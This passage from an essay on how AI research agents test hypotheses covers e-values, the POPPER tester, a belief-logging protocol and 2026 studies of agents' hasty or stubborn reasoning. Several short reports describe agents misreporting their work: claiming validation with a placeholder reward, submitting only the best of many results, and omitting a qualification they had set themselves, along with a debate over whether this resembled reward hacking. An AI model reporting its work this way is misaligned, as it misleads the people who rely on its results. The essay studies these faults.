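These guarantees hold for any sequence of results, even one chosen to mislead the agent. But they only cover how well the agent predicts compared with its best adviser, and do not guarantee that any adviser is correct. If a broken cycler makes every additive fail, even the best adviser will accumulate errors, and the bound will rise with them. The agent also has to keep every adviser running, and each must predict the result of every test. Many scientific hypotheses can't do this, since a hypothesis about one additive, for example, predicts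 nothing about the others.

### Evidence as winnings

Wald's test also assumes that the laboratory can calculate the probability of a result under both hypotheses. For a claim such as "this gene regulates that process", often nobody can say how strong the effect should be if the claim is true. The *null hypothesis*, usually the claim that there is no effect, is easier to specify.

An *e-value* measures evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) explains it with a bet. A sceptic starts with one dollar, bets against the null at the odds it implies, and reinvests the money in each round. If the null is true, the sceptic cannot expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence that the null is false. Because the money carries over, the gains from successive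 experiments multiply. The sceptic can stop, continue or switch to another experiment at any point.

The null hypothesis for the battery additive is that it is useless. A bet that multiplies the stake by 2.25 after a pass and by 1/6 after a failure is fair under this null, because the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1. The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. Four straight passes turn $1 into almost $26.

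*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard threshold, which comes from Ville's inequality. If the null is true, the probability that the running total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A researcher who rejects the null at a total of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, no matter how often they check. Ordinary p-values do not have this property. A researcher who runs a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

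Sadhuka and colleagues use such totals to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. Their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. A separate program scores each step, and the run ends if the evidence against success crosses a threshold set with data from earlier runs. On one dataset, this preserved up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

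The choice of null determines what crossing the threshold means. To refute the battery hypothesis, a laboratory would use "the additive works" as the null. Each failure would then multiply the total by 6, and each pass would multiply it by 4/9. Two straight failures would bring the total to 36, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER, the automated tester built by Huang and colleagues, makes the opposite choice. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, its null is that ZAP70 does not. POPPER receives a hypothesis from outside and works through these steps:

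1. **Design:** One agent, the test designer, derives something measurable from the hypothesis and proposes a statistical test of it. It sees the names and columns of the available datasets but not the data. It also reviews its own proposal for relevance, feasibility and overlap with earlier tests.
2. **Relevance check:** A language model scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the system discards proposals with low scores.
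3. **Execution:** A second agent writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value.
4. **Conversion:** The system turns the p-value p into an e-value, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the earlier e-values.
5. **Decision:** If the product is at least 1/α, POPPER rejects the null and counts the hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a maximum number of tests.

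The conversion works because, if the null is true, a valid p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 or leans towards higher values, so the average of κp^(κ−1) is at most 1. The figures Huang and colleagues report for ZAP70 match κ = 1/2, which makes the e-value 1/(2√p). A p-value below 0.25 then raises the running total, and a higher one lowers it. Two tests with p-values of 0.05 give a total of 5, and three give about 11, just past the threshold of 10 for α = 10%.

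With this setting, a failed test can at most halve the total, because the highest possible p-value, 1, converts to an e-value of 0.5. In the battery example, by contrast, a failure divided the odds by 6. POPPER penalizes failures lightly because a high p-value may come from an underpowered or poorly chosen test, and the conversion does not account for how likely a true hypothesis was to pass.

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions. The most demanding is that if the main null is true, the null of every individual test is true. One of the ZAP70 tests looked for a correlation across tissues between the activity of ZAP70 and interleukin-2 pathway genes. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and produce interleukin-2, so differences in the number of T cells between tissues could produce a correlation even if ZAP70 did not regulate interleukin-2. The relevance check is supposed to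 catch such tests, but it relies on a language model's judgement.

POPPER also assumes that each e-value is valid given the earlier data, and that the agents' training was independent of the data they analyse. This independence is hard to guarantee for public datasets about well-studied genes, since a language model may have read papers that used those datasets. The decision to stop must also depend only on data already seen.

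### Recomputing the ZAP70 result

Huang and colleagues report a final total of 30.78 for ZAP70, but the three p-values they list give about twice that:

| Round | Test | P-value | E-value | Total from the listed p-values | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that affect ZAP70 activity | None | None | 2.67 | None |
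| 4 | Rare variants in ZAP70 | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 61.5 | 30.78 |

A factor of one half from the third round would give the reported total, within rounding. A p-value of 1 converts to an e-value of one half, so the software may have treated a test that produced no p-value as a complete failure. In the published algorithm, such a test leaves the total unchanged.

The difference does not affect the verdict, because both totals are well above the threshold of 10. The extra factor also does not weaken the protection against false validations, since it only lowers the total. But with a threshold of 50, which corresponds to α = 2%, the hypothesis would have passed only with the higher total. A developer should therefore check that the software treats missing results as the written rule requires.

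### How often POPPER is right

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of 20 hypotheses about genes that regulate immune signals. To create cases where the null hypothesis was true, they shuffled the columns of the datasets, which destroys any real relationship between the columns. They set α at 10% and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

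| | False hypotheses validated | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Interleukin-2 genes | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Interferon-gamma genes | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The error rates were close to or below the 10% target. Without the relevance check, they rose to 34% and 30% on the two gene sets, so much of POPPER's reliability depends on choosing relevant tests. It also depends on the model, since POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses when it used a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

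Shuffling the data is a limited check because it removes misleading correlations along with real effects. The trials therefore show that POPPER rarely validates a hypothesis because of chance, but they don't measure how often it mistakes a correlation for regulation. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which POPPER wrongly validated the gene RAB39A as a regulator of interleukin-2. It had analysed variants that affect the gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of immune cell, and treated the strong result as evidence about interleukin-2.

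For comparison with POPPER, nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two of 18 interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's error and success rates did not differ significantly from theirs, and it worked 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. But with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, one different answer changes a rate by 11 percentage points, so the study was too small to detect a moderate difference in accuracy.

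Even perfect control of the error rate does not guarantee that most validated hypotheses are true. If POPPER tested 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, and validated 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it would validate 60 true hypotheses and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a method that raises the threshold with the number of hypotheses tested. To accept 60 of 1,000 hypotheses while keeping the share of false ones among them to 10% on average, the method would require each accepted hypothesis to have an e-value of at least 167.

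### Unvalidated does not mean refuted

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null rather than the hypothesis being tested. If it succeeds, the hypothesis is validated. If it reaches its maximum number of tests without success, the hypothesis is "unvalidated", which means only that POPPER did not find enough evidence for it. POPPER has no lower threshold at which it concludes that the hypothesis is false.

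The instructions for POPPER's final summary blur this distinction by requiring the language model to conclude "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null, even if it judges the hypothesis to be true. In the trials, POPPER failed to validate between 36% and 42% of the true hypotheses, so a scientist who took such summaries literally would reject about four true hypotheses in ten.

On DiscoveryBench, POPPER failed to validate 36.2% of true hypotheses and 89.7% of false ones, so a failure to validate divides the odds that a hypothesis is true by about 2.5. A validation multiplies them by about 6. A hypothesis that starts at even odds should therefore have about a 29% chance of being true if POPPER does not validate it, and about 86% if it does. At 29%, it may well deserve another test with better data.

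### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A system can also have thresholds in both directions. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, Takahara and Mizoguchi's record-keeping system, has an upper threshold of 0.8 for marking a hypothesis "supported" and a lower threshold of 0.2 for marking it "refuted". Software rejects any verdict that does not meet its threshold. An agent that shelves a hypothesis as "dormant" must state a reason.

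The protocol also requires the agent to attach evidence whenever it changes a probability. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, the agent must certify that the setup was adequate and the result valid. Without this certification, the evidence goes into the log but the probability stays the same. An agent using the protocol for battery research could therefore record a failure from a suspect cycler without counting it against the additive.

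The thresholds are much looser than Wald's, since 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. If the agent updated by Bayes' rule, one failure would take the battery additive from 50% to 14%, and the agent could mark it refuted. Two passes would take it to 84%, enough for "supported". But under the protocol, the agent states a new figure after each piece of evidence and explains it in writing, rather than calculating it, so two agents with identical results could reach different verdicts.

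Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions in materials science. In each, an agent had to find which crystal structures a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for a family of compounds, and explain why. For one family, the agent gave a plausible electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. A revised version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. These two refutations led the agent to an exception that became part of its final rule. In all three tasks, the agent tested its final rule in a way Lakatos would have approved of, by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

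On one of the questions, they also compared this agent with one that used the same language model but only planned, acted and revised its plan. Each agent did three runs. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The agent with the protocol updated its stated beliefs after evidence 78% of the time. This difference is partly a result of the design, because the protocol supplied a tool for recording beliefs and the analysis counted its use. The planning agent did not write down revised beliefs unprompted, but the comparison does not show that its conclusions were less accurate.

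A more worrying finding is that every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its high-probability hypotheses severely enough. If ten hypotheses each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was false. A perfect record could therefore mean that the agent's starting probabilities were too low or that its tests were too easy.

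Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, so some already met the threshold for "supported" before any test of their own. These starting values can be too high, because a merged hypothesis that asserts everything its parents assert cannot be more probable than the least probable parent.

The agent also chose its own tests, certified its own evidence and set its own probabilities, so the log records the probabilities at each step but doesn't show whether they were justified. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or a separate auditor agent to review the evidence and the updates. An auditor could also require a new test, designed by another agent, for any hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7.

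## How AI research agents treat failed tests

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol requires an agent to record how each result changes its beliefs. Most systems have no such requirement, and Filbry and colleagues note that they score hypotheses by rules of thumb instead of tracking probabilities. How agents in these systems respond to a failed test depends largely on the underlying language model. Researchers who studied these agents in 2026 found that they drop hypotheses after a single weak test, much as the one-strike rule would require, but also stick with conclusions and projects that the evidence no longer supports.

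### Giving up too early

The most detailed evidence of haste comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

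One question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design a detector for these drops that used the model's internal workings. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

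Kirgis and colleagues blame small datasets and underpowered methods for the rejections. A calculation shows how little six weak tests can establish. Suppose each approach has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and that a useless approach fails its test 90% of the time. All six then fail:

| | Chance that a given approach works | Chance that at least one of the six works |
|---|---|---|
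| Before any test | 20% | 74% |
| After weak tests, which a working approach fails 50% of the time | 12% | 54% |
| After strong tests, which a working approach fails 10% of the time | 3% | 15% |

After six weak tests, it is still more likely than not that one of the approaches works. The agent had enough time and money to run larger tests of the most promising ones. Kirgis and colleagues did not show that any of the six would have succeeded, so the run is evidence that the agent rejected approaches too early, but not that it missed a discovery. However, both sets of original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

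The second question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had mainly hoped to show that traits would carry over to behaviours it had not trained, but it dropped that claim after an early test found no effect.

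Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each quick rejection left them with less interesting ones. David Africa, an author of the original paper on personality traits, noticed that the agent's ideas became narrower and duller each time it dropped one. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and different software. This agent also ran underpowered tests and reported a negative result. The two Claude agents had finished with more than half of their credit unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its credit trying one hypothesis after another, had little left when it began to test a candidate on a larger scale, and ran out in just over two days. A shortage of credit therefore partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's weak tests, but it can't explain those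 of the Claude agents.

Agents make a related mistake when they write up their results, treating one that is not statistically significant as proof that no effect exists. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, shared them on a common server and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. By Maier's account, 552 abstracts reported null results, and 68% of these made this mistake.

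A non-significant result can be very weak evidence against an effect. Suppose a test uses a significance level of 5% and has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. It will give a non-significant result 70% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it is not. A researcher who gave the effect a 50% chance of being real before the test should still give it a 42% chance afterward.

Maier's figure does not show how many of the agents' conclusions were false, because some of the tests may have been large enough to support them. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people at this. Two of Google's Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints and rated the agents' claims about two points higher out of ten for how well they matched their evidence. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured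 procedure for replicating results.

Some agents in the same project also mistook an infrastructure problem for a finding. They plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. As with the broken battery cycler, the fault was outside the system under test, which the requests had never reached.

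### Holding on too long

Once the TabPFN agent had concluded that no detector was possible, it became much slower to abandon an idea. It sent its draft to AI reviewers for ten rounds of criticism, and each round ended in a "weak reject". In its own final review, the agent noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing else would work. It responded to such objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and never went back to designing detectors.

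The agent working on personality traits behaved similarly, although it accepted results that went against particular claims. Late in the run, it ran a fair comparison between its method and a rival one, which overturned the main claim of its paper. It reported this and revised the paper but did not start again with a different approach. Both agents could have handed the question to a subagent, a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the earlier attempts. They often used subagents for other work but rarely for this.

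Ríos-García and colleagues looked for similar behaviour on a larger scale. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule or working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. They then studied the *traces* (records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results) of some runs. The agent collected evidence but did not use it in 68% of traces, never revised a hypothesis in 71%, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

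In one trace, an agent was trying to identify a molecule with a known formula. A tool returned 20 possible structures, including the correct one. The agent said it should analyse the list, but then ran another calculation and guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

These percentages come from a sample of 626 traces, far fewer than 25,000. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old by now, and the newest version dates from September 2025. A trace counts towards the 68% if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it.

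The figures for each model give a fairer picture:

| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks even though it left evidence unused most often, probably because it also made the most tool calls. The second and third rows give a rough estimate of how often an agent revised a belief when it had a reason to. At most 64% of Claude's traces contained either a revision or an unresolved contradiction, and 41% contained a revision, so Claude revised a belief at least once in at least 64% (41/64) of the traces where evidence conflicted with a hypothesis. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and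 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. These agents often failed to revise their beliefs, but far less often than the 26% figure suggests.

Even these estimates are uncertain. Another passage of the paper gives revision rates of only 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample, but it could label only what the agents had written down, so an agent that considered a result without mentioning it would seem to have ignored it.

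Ríos-García and colleagues also tested stubbornness more directly. They replayed most of an earlier failed run to a new agent as if it were the agent's own work, then let the agent continue. When the task was to identify molecules or dissolved ions, the agents succeeded at most 12% of the time, although agents without that history solved the same tasks 20% to 80% of the time. On a machine-learning task, where the steps are more routine, success stayed at 40% or higher. The agents seem to have trusted the mistaken reasoning replayed to them. However, the ion task gives each agent a limited amount of solution, so some may have failed because the replayed steps had already used it up.

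An agent can also protect a hypothesis by changing the test. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and older Claude models. Three of the four failed. In one, a complicated new method was taking too long to train, so the agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler, more familiar method. Any result would then have been about the simpler method, not the original idea. In another case, an agent announced that it had validated its hypothesis when the experiment used a placeholder instead of a real reward signal.

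Selective reporting has a similar effect. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) summarizes a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the others. When the evaluators removed the effect of this selection, little of the improvement was left. A rule that tolerates some failures can't work if the agent doesn't report them.

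### Answers that survive reversed evidence

In the studies above, it is hard to know what an agent should have concluded from its evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, solved this problem by editing the evidence themselves. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. For each question, they prepared several versions of the data:

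- In the *null* version they shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the answer.
- In the *withdrawn* version they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- In the *flipped* version they changed the data to support a different answer.

They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agent on each version.

Agents using Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% without any data, so they could get most of the answers from prior knowledge or by ruling out other options. Zhang and Li then calculated *evidence-grounded accuracy*, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or says the data can't settle the question when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is flipped. By this measure, the agents scored 41%.

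AI research agents often noticed edits to the data but kept their answers. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing, then chose it as "the only option left". The benchmark that supplied the question scored this answer as fully correct.

Part of the gap between 95% and 41% may reflect reasonable behaviour. An agent can sometimes find the correct answer by elimination even after the evidence for it is deleted, because the evidence against the other answers remains. A Bayesian scientist might also distrust a file that contradicts a textbook. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of the usual answer. It expects to see reversed data 2% of the time if that answer is right, because of labelling mistakes, and 90% of the time if it is wrong. After seeing reversed data,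 the agent should still be about 69% sure of the usual answer.

An honest agent in that position would report both its belief and the conflict with the data. This earns no credit under Zhang and Li's measure when the evidence is flipped, because only switching counts. But the questions were meant to test whether an agent can analyse the data it is given, and an agent that gives the familiar answer without mentioning the conflict hides what a scientist would want to know. A laboratory that used such an agent to look for an exception to a well-known rule could miss the exception even when it appeared in the data.

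### Hasty about hypotheses, stubborn about projects

An agent can have both faults because dropping a hypothesis and dropping a project are separate decisions. The TabPFN agent could easily replace one detector with another, but once it had a draft paper, starting again would have meant discarding days of code, results and text. It applied something like the one-strike rule to each detector but followed no rule for when to abandon the paper.

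Giving too much weight to failed small tests can lead an agent to reject hypotheses too early and then to become more confident in a negative conclusion. If a working detector fails half of all small tests, an agent that keeps running them will keep collecting failures. It may count each failure as support for its claim that no detector works, although such failures are likely even if the claim is false.

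In Lakatos's terms, the idea that TabPFN's internal workings can reveal a fall in accuracy was the hard core of a young research programme, and the six detectors belonged to its protective belt. He would have let the agent discard all six, but he would have protected the core from refutation for longer than fourteen hours to give the programme time to progress. He would have been much less patient with the negative paper. The agent spent days on it, and each caveat answered an objection without predicting anything new, which Lakatos considered the mark of a degenerating programme.

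Prior knowledge may also matter. The biology questions had familiar answers, which the agents were slow to give up, while the detectors were new ideas that nothing in the model's training had confirmed. A Bayesian agent would also treat the two differently, but it would lower its confidence in a new idea only as much as the strength of the test justified. This is a conjecture, because it compares studies that used different models and tasks.

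Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why their agents failed. The paper calls the problem a lack of creative problem solving, because the agents proposed good ideas at the start but could not redesign a weak experiment. Some coauthors instead see faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", in which the agents could not abandon a belief once they had adopted it. Some collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended work. The core team rejected that description because it found no sign the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results to make a claim look stronger.

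The cause matters to a developer because it determines the remedy. An agent that lacks ideas needs a better proposer. If an agent misjudges how much a small test can show, the software could require it to estimate the test's power before rejecting a hypothesis. If an agent is stuck on a belief, another agent that has not seen the earlier work may do better.

The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations. It covered two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots without the model's reasoning mode. The task required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. A software fault reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the other agent had only five resets and failed in the same way.

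The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The study's core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Able to update, but not always doing so

An agent may handle a failed test badly because it can't interpret the result, or because it can but doesn't try. Filbry and colleagues tested the first possibility with an invented world called ProteinWorld, in which an agent chooses measurements to work out which of several classes a protein belongs to. The agent is told the starting probability of each class and how likely each class is to produce each result. Since the classes and measurements are made up, the agent can't rely on remembered facts.

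After each measurement, the agent states its new probabilities, and Filbry and colleagues compare them with the correct ones, given by Bayes' rule. They measure the gap with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the classes, where p is the correct probability and q is the agent's. They chose this version because it penalizes discarding a still plausible hypothesis too soon, which they consider the more serious mistake in science.

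For example, suppose there are two classes and Bayes' rule gives one of them a probability of 20%. If the agent gives that class a probability of one in a million, the smallest value the scoring allows, the gap is about 2.3. If the agent leaves 20% on a class that Bayes' rule has ruled out, the gap is about 0.2. Early rejection therefore produces a gap about ten times as large as holding on too long does.

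The models without a reasoning mode generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. Filbry and colleagues also built a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which no simple formula gives the answer. Models that could write and run code came close to the correct probabilities there.

The arithmetic of updating is no longer the main obstacle for these models. But ProteinWorld gives the agent numbers that a real project lacks. Nobody told the TabPFN agent how often a working detector would fail a small test. It could have estimated this by simulating data with a known signal and counting how often its test missed it. A battery laboratory does the same when it tests an additive already known to work.

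Other evidence suggests that agents can often follow a result but don't. Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of their tasks so that the agents could not recognize the familiar answer. The share of runs that followed flipped evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data correctly, but their prior knowledge interfered when the names were visible.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that ignored its own rule. It was measuring how much embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode data, added to a result. Before seeing any results, it planned control tests with shuffled embeddings and wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim. The shuffled embeddings produced changes as large as the real ones, but the agent reported the gain in the abstract without the qualification. After a reviewer pointed this out, the agent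 wrote that a gain due to the embeddings "was not established".

Agents sometimes correct themselves without such help. In the first laboratory of the project that Maier describes, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Another agent saw a warning about errors in other agents' submissions and, within two minutes, checked its own code, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew its paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

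Agents may also need prompting when they choose what to test. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an evaluation in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis without being asked, whereas human researchers do so more freely. An agent that never hypothesizes that something has no effect may be less likely to plan a test that could show the absence of an effect.

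Written instructions do not always stop agents from committing too early. After seeing this problem in their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told later agents to explore for longer and blocked them from writing a paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent studying personality traits still stopped exploring after five hours. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software that ran the agents, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is much the same mistake it was supposed to prevent.

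On some tasks, older models at least may have lacked the ability to update on evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues showed their agents the first one or two steps of a successful run, which improved results on routine tasks. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents did better only after seeing almost the whole solution, so a reminder to update would probably not have been enough.

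Software can make an agent take a step that it is capable of but might skip if only instructed to take it. For example, a program could prevent the agent from marking a hypothesis as rejected until it has estimated how often a true hypothesis would fail the test. If the estimate is 50%, one failure can at most halve the odds in favour of the hypothesis, even if a false hypothesis would always fail. The program could then require a stronger test.

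An AI research agent must not treat every failed check as a refutation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tries to trace each number in an agent's paper to the experiment that produced it. When the checker approved a number, human reviewers agreed 78 times out of 85. But of the numbers it could not trace, the reviewers traced 57% in one sample and 72% in another. Deleting every number the checker failed to approve would therefore have removed more sound numbers than unsound ones.

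## Judging progress before the outcome is known

Even after its numbers have been checked, an agent still has to decide when to abandon a whole line of research. Lakatos would let it continue while the programme is progressive, which requires new predictions that succeed. Those successes may take decades to arrive, but the agent has to choose its next experiment now.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, thought this difficulty was fatal. His *Consolations for the Specialist* pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Unless Lakatos's standard includes a time limit, it never obliges scientists to abandon a research programme, because they can always hope for a recovery. But Lakatos's own argument against instant rejection applies again when the limit expires: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait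 a little longer?"

In 1974, Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. One attributed the differences to environment and the other to heredity, and Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the environmental programme took the lead after James Flynn reported in 1987 that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. A funder who had relied on Urbach's verdict would have learned of the mistake thirteen years later.

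No time limit is completely safe, but a developer can compare the drawbacks of different limits. In the following example, each new prediction has a 20% chance of succeeding if the programme is sound and a 5% chance of succeeding by luck if it is unsound. The agent initially considers a programme equally likely to be sound or unsound, and ends it if its first few predictions all fail.

| Failures allowed | Sound programmes ended | Unsound programmes saved by luck | Chance that a programme with this many straight failures is sound |
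|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 15% |
| 20 | 1% | 64% | 3% |

Whether the agent should wait a little longer depends on its alternatives. If the best alternative is an untried programme with a 10% chance of being sound, the agent should stay with the old one until it has failed 13 times in a row. If untried programmes are as promising as the old one was at the start, and take no time or money to set up, the agent should switch after the first failure. This only partly answers Feyerabend, because the calculation depends on the success rate of a sound programme, which nobody knows for a new kind of research.

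### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos replied in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. He thought scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He therefore wanted the scores of rival programmes "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

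Lakatos advised journal editors to refuse papers that defend a degenerating programme with ad hoc changes, and research foundations to refuse to fund the programme. If they follow this advice, they may kill a programme that would have recovered. If they don't, calling a programme degenerating has no practical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, building on a political analogy of Feyerabend's, compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no worked-out answer, and the problem is still open.

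The reply is more useful to a human scientist than to a discovery agent. A scientist who loses a grant can continue in private, as Lakatos expected, but an agent can't, because every experiment uses part of its budget. Whoever controls that budget has the role of the research foundation and needs a rule for when to refuse further experiments. A developer can use Lakatos's reply as a rule for keeping records, but not for deciding when to stop.

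The rule about records still has some value. An agent that continues after nine failed predictions would have to report all nine and explain why it should test another. The people who pay for the experiments could then overrule it.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan separated two decisions that Feyerabend's dilemma treats as one. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces the distinction to Laudan's 1977 work. In the *context of acceptance*, scientists choose among competing theories based on the evidence so far. In the *context of pursuit*, they decide which ideas to work on. A scientist can work on a theory without believing it, or believe a theory that leaves little research worth doing.

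Laudan also proposed that scientists are rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals (von Eckardt 1990, *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*). The rate of progress is how the problem-solving effectiveness of the tradition's theories changes over time. A young tradition that has solved six problems this year could deserve more work than an old one that has solved ninety in total but only one this year, even though the old one deserves more belief.

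The rule needs no time limit, because it compares programmes with one another. But a programme that has only just started has no rate of progress, so the rule gives no reason to begin one. The rate also depends on how much work a programme receives. If one programme solves three problems with ten experiments in a month, and another solves one with two in the same month, the first is ahead per month and the second is ahead per experiment. An agent that measures progress per month will keep giving more experiments to whichever programme already has the most. Von Eckardt criticized the rule, focusing on a controversy over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

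Later philosophers proposed other criteria. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several, including an idea's empirical fertility, its conceptual viability and its potential to form a coherent whole. *What Should We Do in Science?* treats past success as one criterion among many, and quotes the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who thought an idea's promise for future innovation mattered more than its track record. It also gives a reason to support untested alternatives: scientists will need something else to turn to if the best current theory runs into a crisis.

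A discovery agent can apply Laudan's distinction by recording the probability of each programme's central claims separately from the programme's share of the budget. The probability should change only with evidence, while the budget share can also depend on cost, the value of a success and what other programmes offer. The agent still needs a measure of promise, and philosophers and statisticians have suggested several that software could compute.

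### Predictions registered in advance
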